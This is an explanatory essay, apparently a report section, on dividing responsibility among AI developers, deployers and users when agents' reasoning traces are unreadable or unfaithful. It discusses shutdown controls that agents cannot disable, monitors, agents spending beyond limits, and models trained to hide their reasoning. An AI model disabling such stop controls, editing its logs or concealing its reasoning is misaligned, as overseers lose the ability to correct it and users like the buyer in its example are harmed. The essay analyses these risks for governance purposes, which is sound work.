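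While the agent searches, Marta can follow a plain-language log of its actions, with entries such as "Opened nine listings", "Asked a seller about the battery" and "Added a laptop to the basket: €365 plus €18 delivery". The deployer's software should write these entries from its record of the agent's tool calls, rather than ask the model to describe its own work. It should also keep the full technical record for any later investigation.

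For many practical questions, this log is a better source than the trace. Marta can see what the agent bought, whom it contacted and how much it spent, and compare the entries with the marketplace's order confirmation.

The agent should ask for approval only before costly or irreversible steps. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would ask eight times. About half of the sample came from software engineering, so the share for shopping could be different. Marta's purchase, though, needs only one approval, just before the agent pays and sends the seller her address.

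The approval screen should show the laptop, its condition, the seller, the €383 total, the delivery date and whether Marta can return it. The deployer should take these details from the marketplace's checkout page, because the agent's description might be wrong. If the price changes after Marta approves the purchase, she should have to approve it again. The screen could also show one argument for the purchase and one against, such as a low price and a worn battery. Palod and colleagues' results give some reason to try this, but not enough to rely on it.

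Reversible actions give Marta another chance to correct a mistake. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days if they buy from a business, but not if they buy from a private individual. The deployer could restrict the agent to laptops that Marta can return, or delay each order by half an hour so that she can cancel it. Either option might make her miss a bargain. Sharing her address with the seller can't be undone, so the agent should not do it before she approves the purchase.

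Marta also needs a stop button that the agent cannot disable. If the log shows that the agent is about to buy a second laptop, pressing the button should make separate software shut down the agent and any other agents it has started, cancel the card number and end the agent's access to her marketplace account. A message telling the model to stop would help only if the model obeyed. The agent must not have permission to change the shutdown software, the log or its own spending limit. After the agent stops, the software should show Marta which steps are complete, so she knows whether the seller already has her money.

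| Measure | Who must build it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The deployer, with a bank enforcing the spending limit | The agent buys a bad laptop for less than €400 |
| Plain-language log | The deployer | Marta does not read it in time |
| Approval before payment | The deployer, using details from the marketplace | She overlooks the worn battery |
| Reversible purchase | The seller and the marketplace, with the deployer excluding sales that are final | She notices the fault after the return period |
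| Stop control | The deployer and the company hosting the agent, with the bank cancelling the card | The payment has already gone through |

The model's developer has little to build for these measures unless it also sells the shopping agent, so a deployer can use them even with a closed model whose trace it never sees. But the deployer cannot build all of them alone, because it needs the bank to enforce the limit and the marketplace to supply accurate prices and accept returns.

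### What the limits cannot show

Suppose a seller named Samir had offered a better laptop for €340, and his listing was among the 62 the agent found but not the nine it opened. The agent may have had a good reason to skip it, such as a late delivery date, or it may have skipped Samir because of his name. The log would look the same in either case. Marta would see nothing wrong on the approval screen, since the laptop the agent chose was within her budget and matched its description.

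The measures limit what the agent can spend, access and finalize, and none of them has failed, but they do not test its reasons for choosing one seller over another. To find out whether names affect the choice, the deployer would have to swap them and rerun the search, as the lender in Vienna did with addresses.

The deployer could also hide sellers' names from the agent until it has made its choice. This is a narrow permission too, but it limits the information the agent can use rather than the actions it can take. It would keep the names from influencing the choice, but the agent might still infer sellers' backgrounds from their neighbourhoods or the way they write, so the deployer would still need to test for bias.

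### What different people can check

Professional users can do the most checking, if they have the time and a way to verify the result. A programmer can run an agent's code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that verifying an agent's work may take significant effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance, so its findings about experienced programmers may not apply there.

Someone who can verify the result may have little use for the trace. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw no explanation and 64% when they saw the raw trace. These subgroups were small, so the trace may not have caused the difference. Still, a hospital would probably benefit more from giving a doctor time to check an agent's recommendation against the patient's records than from asking her to read a long trace.

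Consumers can check things they already know, such as what they wanted to buy, how much they can spend and where they live. Marta can confirm that €383 is within her budget and that the address is correct. She cannot reasonably judge whether the agent compared all 62 listings fairly or whether its software is secure. If the deployer asks her to approve those things too, her click will not show that anyone has checked them.

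Affected people such as Samir cannot check anything. He does not know that an agent found his listing, and he has no log to read, no purchase to approve and no stop button. Some limits can still protect him, such as a cap on how many messages the agent may send to one seller, or a rule that it may not post reviews. He depends on tests by the deployer or an outside examiner for a fair chance at the sale.

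## By what principle should the duty be divided?

If Marta's shopping agent skipped Samir's listing because of his name, the developer, the deployer and Marta could each blame one of the others, as in the cheesecake case. Writers on law, economics and computing have suggested dividing such duties according to who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who controls its cause, who profits, who has the information, or who deals with the affected person.

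| The duty falls on whoever... | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| can prevent the harm most cheaply | Keeps reasoning readable, if many deployers benefit | Runs checks that depend on the setting, such as changing an address and rerunning a decision | Checks facts the user already knows, such as a budget |
| controls the cause | Answers for training and architecture | Answers for instructions, tools and permissions | Answers for the goals it sets |
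| profits | Pays in proportion to income from the model | Pays in proportion to income from the product | Pays if it is a business that saves money; a consumer pays little |
| has the information | Discloses how the model reasons and how it did in tests | Discloses how the agent performs in use | Reports mistakes it notices |
| deals with the affected person | Owes that person nothing directly | Gives reasons for the decision | Gives reasons if it makes the decision, as a hospital does |

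All five principles would place little of the duty on a consumer like Marta. They conflict most over closed models, where the developer has the trace but the deployer has to deal with the person who wants an explanation.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

Until the 1960s, economists who studied accidents asked only how best to compensate the victims, according to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's book of the same name. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) concludes that, for efficiency, the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If bargaining cost nothing, the law would not need to choose that party, because whoever stood to lose would pay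 the cheapest preventer to act. But strangers cannot negotiate over accidents that have not happened yet, so the law has to put the cost on whoever would have agreed to prevent the accident.

Suppose that 40 deployers build agents on the same closed model. (All figures here are invented.) Each expects to lose €50,000 a year to its agents' mistakes, for a total of €2 million. The developer could keep the model's reasoning readable for €400,000 a year, which would let people catch enough mistakes to halve each deployer's losses. Alternatively, each deployer could halve its own losses with a monitor that costs €15,000 a year.

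| Number of deployers | Loss avoided by either measure | Cost of readable reasoning | Cost of monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €250,000 | €400,000 | €150,000 |
| 26 | €650,000 | €400,000 | €390,000 |
| 27 | €675,000 | €400,000 | €405,000 |
| 40 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |

Readable reasoning costs the same however many firms use it, so the developer becomes the cheaper party once there are 27 deployers. With only ten, readable reasoning would cost more than it saved. With 40, requiring monitors as well would not be worthwhile, because they would cost another €600,000 and, if they halved the remaining losses, save only €500,000.

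A court or legislature will rarely have figures like these. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. That would often be the developer, which can change its terms of service for all 40 deployers at once, while the deployers would first have to find each other and agree. Calabresi and Hirschoff use similar reasoning in their test for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). The court looks for the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and does not have to weigh them itself. With a closed model, neither party is ideally placed, because only the developer can study the traces and only the deployer knows what a mistake costs in its line of work.

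The cheapest avoider of a harm can also be its victim. If Samir could avoid discrimination with almost no effort by selling under a different name, a rule based only on cost would leave the problem to him. Calabresi and Melamed accept that a society may also assign rights according to how it wants wealth distributed and what it considers just, though they admit that it is hard to say what "justice" adds to efficiency and distribution. In Samir's case, justice adds a good deal, because he should not have to hide his name to sell a laptop.

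### When neither party can do it alone

If we change one assumption, so that the monitor works only on readable reasoning and nobody reads the reasoning without a monitor, then either measure alone saves nothing. Together, the two measures cut losses by 80%, which saves €1.6 million for a total cost of €1 million.

If the law puts every loss on the developer, the deployers have no reason to buy monitors. The developer could pay them €15,000 each to do so and come out ahead, but it would have to check that they left the monitors on. If the law puts every loss on the deployers, they need the developer to make the model's reasoning readable. Each deployer would gain €40,000 from the two measures and spend €15,000 on the monitor, so it could pay the developer up to €25,000. The developer would need 16 customers paying that much to cover its costs, and it might refuse to sell at all for fear that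 a rival would copy the traces.

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain, in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, that the cheapest-avoider rule suits accidents that either party could prevent alone, but not those where both have to take care. Splitting every loss in fixed shares does not always work either, because each party then saves only a fraction of the loss that its care prevents. In this example an even split would work, but a split of 70% to the developer and 30% to the deployers would not. Each deployer would then bear €15,000 of its €50,000 loss, and a €15,000 monitor would save it only €12,000. The deployers would therefore go without monitors, and the developer's spending would be wasted.

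A better approach gives each party its own duty and makes it liable for failing in that duty. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. By that standard, a deployer is negligent if it declines to spend €15,000 on a monitor that would have prevented €40,000 of losses, and the developer is negligent if it declines to spend €400,000 on readable reasoning that would have prevented €1.6 million. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that both parties will then take the right amount of care if the court sets the standard correctly. They also warn that courts find this difficult, and it would be especially difficult here because the leading developers do not yet measure legibility in the same way.

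### Control, profit, information and contact

Blaming whoever controlled the cause seems fair, but it requires some way to tell how much each party contributed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's contribution as

κ = (probability of the harm given what happened) − (probability of the harm if that party's decisions had been neutralised).

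A contribution counts only if a reasonably informed party in that role could have foreseen the harm. This condition stops a company from escaping responsibility by testing too little or keeping poor records. In one of their examples, an agent browsing the web sends a poorly targeted search query and then switches to an outside search engine. They attribute the query to whoever wrote the agent's search tool without specifying what it should retrieve, and the switch to the platform operator that failed to restrict where the agent could go. The user's share is negligible unless the user authorised the risk or was warned about it.

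The formula gives misleading results when two measures work only together. Suppose a lender's agent wrongly refuses 10% of applicants. With both readable reasoning and a monitor, it would wrongly refuse only 2%, but with just one of them it would still refuse 10%. If the developer and the lender both did nothing, correcting either party's decision alone leaves the figure at 10%, so κ is zero for both, even though they are the parties most at fault. To avoid this, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if each party had acted while the other also did its part, which assumes the investigator already knows what each should have done.

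The exception for users who received a warning also needs care, because a deployer could use a paragraph of small print to shift responsibility onto its users. People who approve 97% of an agent's requests are unlikely to read that paragraph carefully.

Profit is a poor guide to who can prevent a particular harm, but dividing the duty by profit has some claim to fairness. Developers charge for reasoning tokens that their customers cannot read, so it is reasonable to ask them to spend some of that income on safeguards. An example from Schäfer and Schönenberger adds an economic argument. An activity is worth 100 to a firm, costs 80 with due care and still causes 30 of harm. If the firm has to pay for harm only when it is careless, it will take care, keep 20 and carry on, although the activity costs society more than it is worth. It would stop if it had to pay for all the harm, because it would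 then lose 10.

Lawyers call a related idea enterprise liability. An article published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, proposes applying it to carmakers for all cars, including those people drive themselves. But its reason is that carmakers are best placed to reduce and insure against the losses, which is closer to Calabresi's principle than to a claim about profit.

The developer usually has the information about the reasoning trace, while the deployer knows the trade in which the system is used. Because information can be shared, this principle supports a duty to share it more strongly than a duty to act on it. A party should not be able to reduce its duty by withholding information or choosing not to collect it. Otherwise deployers would have an incentive to keep no logs, and developers to run no tests for unfaithful reasoning.

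Contact with the affected person matters because that person needs someone to ask for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook other parts of responsibility, such as answerability. A bank can owe a refused applicant an answer even if someone else caused the mistake and will pay for it. This principle fails if the party she deals with can't explain the decision, which is why the CJEU made SCHUFA, rather than the bank, explain its credit scores.

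### Many hands and no culprit

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. In government, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she added three more barriers to accountability: developers dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the industry owns software without accepting liability for it.

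Reasoning traces raise the same difficulties. The lender in Vienna wrote its agent's instructions, the developer trained the model, and a separate model wrote the misleading summary. The developer could call the summary's mistake a bug.

One reply is that the problem is worst when people start looking for a culprit only after the harm. *The Problem of Many Hands* distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking approaches to accountability. However many parties are involved, a law or contract can require in advance that the developer record the random choices behind each run and the lender keep the logs. If an investigator later finds the random choices missing, it is clear who failed to record them.

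The responsibility gap is a deeper objection. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented, so it may be unfair to blame anyone.

His argument is strongest for entirely new kinds of harm. It is much weaker for unreadable reasoning, because companies know about the problem before they release or deploy a model. OpenAI could not have predicted every mistake Astra would make, but it had measured the decline in monitorability and could predict that some mistakes would be hard to explain. A lender also chooses to automate refusals with such a model, and it can be held responsible for that choice even if it did not foresee a particular refusal.

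To address the gap, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone always has an incentive to prevent it. Hu and colleagues assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes, but did not. That could be useful when a regulator has ignored a known danger. But if it became the usual answer, companies could make their systems hard to trace and leave the public to deal with the result.

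When people blame an AI system, its share of the fault may end up with someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases about generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them put some blame on the AI. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and divided it again. When they had to move the AI's share, part of it went to the victim or the user and not to the deployer in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is too wide to show how large the shift is, and the participants did not deliberate as a real jury would. Still, the result is a reason to set duties in advance rather than rely on people's sense of blame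 afterwards.

The blame may also fall on whichever employee was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human absorbs the damage and protects the technology. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. They shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and skimped on maintenance.

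A loan officer who approves an agent's refusals after reading only a summary is in a similar position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also objects that, with AI systems generally, the supervisor who approves the last step faces liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error does not.

Elish does not claim that the operators at Three Mile Island were blameless, and not everyone who works with an AI system should be excused. A loan officer who ignores a clear warning has failed at something within her control. Her duty should depend on whether the lender gave her enough information to spot the mistake, enough time to look at it and the authority to stop the refusal. If she had none of these, the lender should answer for putting her in that position, and the developer should answer for any information it wrongly withheld.

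### Should oversight sit with deployers or developers?

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) heard arguments on both sides when it asked the public about AI accountability. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports that some respondents favoured placing the duty on developers because they make critical early decisions, know things that others do not and may be best placed to manage certain risks. The group SaferAI, for example, wanted AI laboratories to assess risks and undergo outside audits before release.

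The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took the other side and told the agency to focus on "operators" because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. Deployers can also fine-tune a model or use it in ways its developer never intended. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves in a particular setting. A developer can test whether its model reasons legibly in general, but it cannot know that the Vienna lender's agent will put so much weight on an applicant's district.

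Many deployers lack the means to take on this duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Shavit and colleagues also warn that monitoring can double the cost of running a model, or more, so deployers may cut back on it to compete on price.

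*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can avoid harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to help as models become more autonomous and as developers know more than operators do. The paper is concerned with catastrophes, but its point about unequal knowledge applies directly to withheld traces. A developer that keeps the trace secret widens the gap in knowledge, so on this argument it should carry more of the duty.

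Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a light duty on deployers alone can make products less safe. In their mathematical model, a developer builds a general-purpose technology, a deployer adapts it, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

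Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the parties split evenly, and adding *s* units costs either party *s*². These numbers are invented to show how the effect arises, and in the full model the parties bargain over the split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
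| Final product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must add 0.6 and final product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without any rule, the final product reaches a safety level of 1.0. If the law requires only the deployer to reach 0.8, the developer can stop spending on safety because the deployer will have to make up the difference. The developer then earns slightly more, the deployer earns much less, and the product is less safe than with no rule. If both have to meet a suitable standard, the product becomes safer and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

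In the model, safety is a single quantity that either party can supply. Readable reasoning is different, because a deployer cannot restore what the developer left out of the trace. The deployer would have to meet the standard by other means, such as tighter limits on what the agent can do, or stop using the AI system. The developer therefore has less freedom to neglect its part than in the model if deployers have more readable alternatives, but almost as much if every competing system is equally hard to read.

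Laufer and colleagues warn that putting all the responsibility on developers could give a "free pass" to firms that use a safe model for dangerous purposes. NTIA concluded that the parties should share responsibility and exchange information. Developers would tell deployers what their systems are meant for, and deployers would report how they had changed the systems and what happened in use.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers, usually both companies, can settle their shares by contract. That may work between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it works less well for a small lender that has to accept the developer's standard terms. A contract between the developer and the lender also does nothing for a loan applicant who never signed it.

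### When the developer has let go of the model

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any of these principles. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, correct them or see how people use them. It may not know who the deployers are, so the exchange of information that NTIA recommends can fail in both directions.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes placing liability first on the deployer who adapts an open model for a particular purpose, because the adaptation creates new risks. For a hosted product that keeps changing in response to its users, it proposes joint liability, because the developer and the deployer may have to work together to fix problems quickly. A deployer of an open model usually has no developer to work with.

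Deployers of open models have better tools. If the Vienna lender had used an open model, it would not have needed a contract with the developer to decrypt a trace or rerun an old application. When individual decisions need checking, the deployer of an open model is in control and can probably do the work most cheaply.

The same is not true of how the model learned to reason. If a developer publishes a model with unreadable traces, 40 deployers would each have to retrain their copy or agree to pay jointly for one improved version. The developer could have fixed the problem once, before release. If release ended all of its duties, a company could avoid the cost of readable reasoning by publishing the weights.

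It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for what it could do before it released the weights. It could test the model's reasoning traces for legibility and faithfulness, publish the results with the weights, and avoid training that teaches the model to hide its reasoning. After release, it can still publish newly discovered faults, and the website that distributes the model could pass those warnings on to people who downloaded it. The developer should not be responsible for a lender that uses the model to refuse loans by postcode, unless it advertised the model for that purpose.

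This would place some burden on small developers and volunteers who earn nothing from their models. A principle based on profit would excuse them, but an applicant refused by a free model is no better off than one refused by an expensive one. A regulator could ask less of small developers whose models few people use, since the benefit of readable reasoning grows with the number of deployers while the work of providing it stays much the same. But nobody knows when an open model is released how popular it will be.

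Openness does not guarantee that deployers will do their part either. Laufer and colleagues mention a related model by Xu and colleagues in which openness backfires when deployers compete and enter the market over time. A chain of unknown firms may also separate the original developer from the final product. One firm fine-tunes the model, another combines it with other software, and a third sells the result. Any firm that retrains the model may change how it reasons, so that firm should repeat the developer's tests and publish the results. If it does not, the last firm can run the tests itself or choose another model. The last firm is also the only one that the affected person is likely to find.

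Sometimes the deployer and the user are the same person. A landlord might download a model, run it on his own computer and use it to choose between tenants. He would have full access to the reasoning trace and probably wouldn't know how to test it, but he can reasonably be expected to read the applications himself.

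## When may another safeguard take the place of an explanation?

When nobody can make a system's reasoning readable, the parties who share the duty to explain it need a way to judge whether another safeguard will do instead. A sensible rule is that the substitute must serve the explanation's purpose about as well as the explanation would. By that rule, substitutes for a readable trace are often good enough for catching errors but less often for contesting a decision. If no substitute meets the rule, the deployer should not use the system for that task.

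### The test for payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards already have a rule like this. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets out how they must protect card data, and an appendix covers "compensating controls", the safeguards a company may use when it cannot meet a requirement as written.

*Compensating Control Requirements for PCI*, a guide from the security company SecureTrust, lists four conditions for a compensating control. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, give a similar level of defence, go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements, and be in proportion to the added risk.

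Without the "above and beyond" condition, a company could make up for a missing safeguard with one it already has to have. For example, a shop that sends its administrators' passwords over a network unencrypted cannot compensate by requiring long passwords, because the standard already demands them and a thief can intercept a long password as easily as a short one.

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, the company must also have a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement, such as an old system that it cannot update. It adds that a new control cannot make up for a requirement the company missed in the past. The council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing controls they helped to design.

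### Applying the test to a trace

The payment-card test starts from a written rule, and a company can look up the stated objective of most of these rules, according to the copy of the appendix on WithPCI. No such rule exists for reasoning traces, so a deployer would first have to write down what people would have used the trace for.

Suppose an insurer in Lisbon uses an agent built on a closed model to decide home water-damage claims. The agent reviews the claimant's letter, photographs and plumber's invoice, then approves or refuses the claim. In one year it refuses 1,000 claims, 80 of them wrongly. If the agent's reasoning traces had been readable and faithful, the insurer's staff could have caught 50 of those mistakes. (These figures are invented.) The insurer considers three substitutes for such traces.

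| Safeguard | Wrongful refusals caught, out of 80 | Already expected of the insurer? | Gives the claimant a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable trace | 50 | – | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Complaints procedure | 20 | Yes | Only if she complains |
| Employee approves each refusal after reading a summary | 15 | Partly | Only what the summary contains |
| Employee decides each refused claim afresh from the documents | 55 | No | Yes, the employee's own reason |

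Only the fresh decision passes. It catches about as many mistakes as the trace would have, and the claimant gets a real reason because the employee, not the agent, has made the decision. At half an hour per claim, it would take 500 hours a year, a little under a third of a full-time job. The insurer might also send someone to inspect the damage before refusing a very large claim, because the risk is greater.

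If the insurer introduced these reviews in the autumn, they would not cover the claims it refused in the spring, and it would have to decide those claims again. It should also document why it needs a closed model. If a readable model would assess the claims equally well, there is no constraint for the reviews to compensate for.

### What insurance supervisors accept

Insurance supervisors allow this kind of substitution, on easier terms. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) promotes consistent insurance supervision across the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) accepts that nobody can fully explain the output of some systems that process images, video or text. If no suitable alternative exists, insurers may develop measures such as data governance or human oversight "to compensate for a lack of explainability".

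The Opinion also covers systems that are hard to explain because a supplier protects its intellectual property. The insurer remains responsible for the system and should reduce the risks through contract clauses, outside audits, testing and monitoring. For these systems, EIOPA does not repeat the condition that no suitable alternative exists. An insurer could therefore pass over a readable model, buy a closed one and cite the supplier's secrecy. The payment-card test would be stricter, because the insurer would have to show a legitimate reason.

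EIOPA's two examples of compensating measures, data governance and human oversight, are also weaker than they sound. Data governance means keeping data complete, accurate and suitable for their purpose. This can prevent mistakes, but it cannot show why the agent refused a particular claim. The Opinion also already expects insurers to have both measures in proportion to the risk. Under the payment-card test, the insurer in Lisbon could count only what it did beyond that.

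EIOPA addresses the Opinion to national supervisors and describes it as guidance on existing insurance law that creates no new requirements. The Opinion does not cover systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, including those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A health insurer therefore could not rely on it to justify an opaque pricing system. GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* adds that in August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA will check how far national supervisors' practices have converged.

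The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, takes a similar position in its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). It says some systems for images, text or video may be inherently hard to explain, but "in view of their benefits" insurers can compensate with human oversight or data management. Supervisors should then judge all of an insurer's safeguards together. This is sensible because several modest measures may protect people better than one strong one, but it also makes it easier to overlook a purpose that none of them serves.

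The IAIS is more candid than EIOPA about the limits of human oversight. Insurers buy many of their AI systems and often cannot see the code or the source of the training data, which makes oversight less effective. Its paper suggests that insurers consider backup systems, mechanical controls on the AI system's inputs and outputs, and kill switches that stop the system under conditions set in advance. These safeguards would help the insurer in Lisbon if the agent suddenly began refusing half of all claims, but not if it was wrongly refusing 80 out of 10,000.

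The paper does not bind insurers directly. In its slides for the *Public background session on the Application Papers on artificial intelligence* (2025), the association says that its core principles needed no changes and that it concentrated on supporting material.

### What bank regulators accept

The most detailed proposal for banks comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) would let regulators waive part of their explainability standards, but only for a model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The gap in explainability between them must also be limited, and regulators should consider how risky the use is.

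In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards. It might have to test frequently whether the model gives consistent results, partly through outsiders, and monitor its output continuously. It might also need stronger data governance and human oversight. Circuit breakers would automatically halt the model in extreme situations. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank itself, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a relevant flaw appeared.

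This comes closer to the payment-card test than either insurance paper does, because the bank must show that a simpler model would do worse to qualify for the exception. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest comparing the models in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. That matters because a complex model may do better only on cases like those in its training data.

They also propose a safeguard that requires no insight into a model. Some banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and regulators can set a floor under the result. If the standard method requires €100 million and the floor is 80% of that, a bank must hold at least €80 million even if its own model calculates €60 million. The floor limits the damage a mistake can do, as the limit on Marta's card does, but it does not help a customer find out why the bank refused her a loan.

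Large language models would struggle to qualify for a waiver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers, and that banks do not know how suppliers trained them. They expect these problems to confine some uses to low-risk work. They cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on other companies' models.

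The paper gives its authors' views, not official policy, and part of its US material is already out of date. It drew on guidance from 2011 and on a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. The handbook covered whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the 2011 guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the handbook among the documents the regulators withdrew.

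The new guidance places few requirements on a bank that uses an opaque agent. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

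In July 2026, the consultancy Charles River Associates reported in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* that the regulators planned to request information about these systems. The guidance therefore offers no test for what could compensate for an unreadable trace. American lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

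American medical law treats opacity differently. Since 2016, it has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must (1) not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, (2) work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, (3) support recommendations to a health professional, and (4) let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

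Two of the FDA's examples show that the last condition can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a ranked list of treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so the FDA considers it a device.

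Good test results alone do not satisfy the condition. In another example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it considers, whether the patients in its test data resemble her own, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The FDA does not mention reasoning traces, and much of what it asks for can be found outside the model. A doctor doesn't need to know how the software arrived at a recommendation to compare it with a published guideline. But she also needs to know which variables affected the recommendation, and an unfaithful trace could mislead her about that. The thyroid traces, for example, could mislead her about the influence of the patient's sex.

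Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however well its makers explain it, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's examples include an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

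Software that fails a condition falls under the rules for devices rather than being banned. Those rules may require the maker to get clearance or approval before selling it, although some devices are exempt and the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for others. When there is a review, the government examines the evidence before the sale. Insurance supervisors, by contrast, largely let insurers design their own compensating measures. The American approach comes closer to the principle that nobody should assess a control they designed.

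The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version published earlier that month. It is final but not binding, whereas the four conditions are part of the statute.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Regulators have mostly assumed that evidence can sometimes replace an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) make the general argument in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, where they treat explanation as one of three ways to hold an AI system accountable, alongside statistical evidence about its results and theoretical guarantees about its behaviour.

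Each safeguard suits a different question. If Marta wants to be sure that her agent cannot spend more than €400, the bank's limit guarantees this, and an explanation of the agent's reasoning would add nothing. If a regulator wants to know whether an insurer refuses more claims from one district than another, it needs statistics. But a claimant who wants to know why the insurer refused her claim cannot learn that from a guarantee or from statistics.

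The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque tools more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Patients accepted these drugs because they worked. London also argues that plausible theories have often misled doctors, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may be worse than an unexplained one that has passed careful trials. On this view, demanding an explanation from a more accurate diagnostic tool could lead to deaths.

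His argument is persuasive when a tool does one defined task and doctors later learn whether it was right. A sepsis alarm is a good example, because the patient's condition soon shows whether the alarm was justified, and nobody has time to read an explanation.

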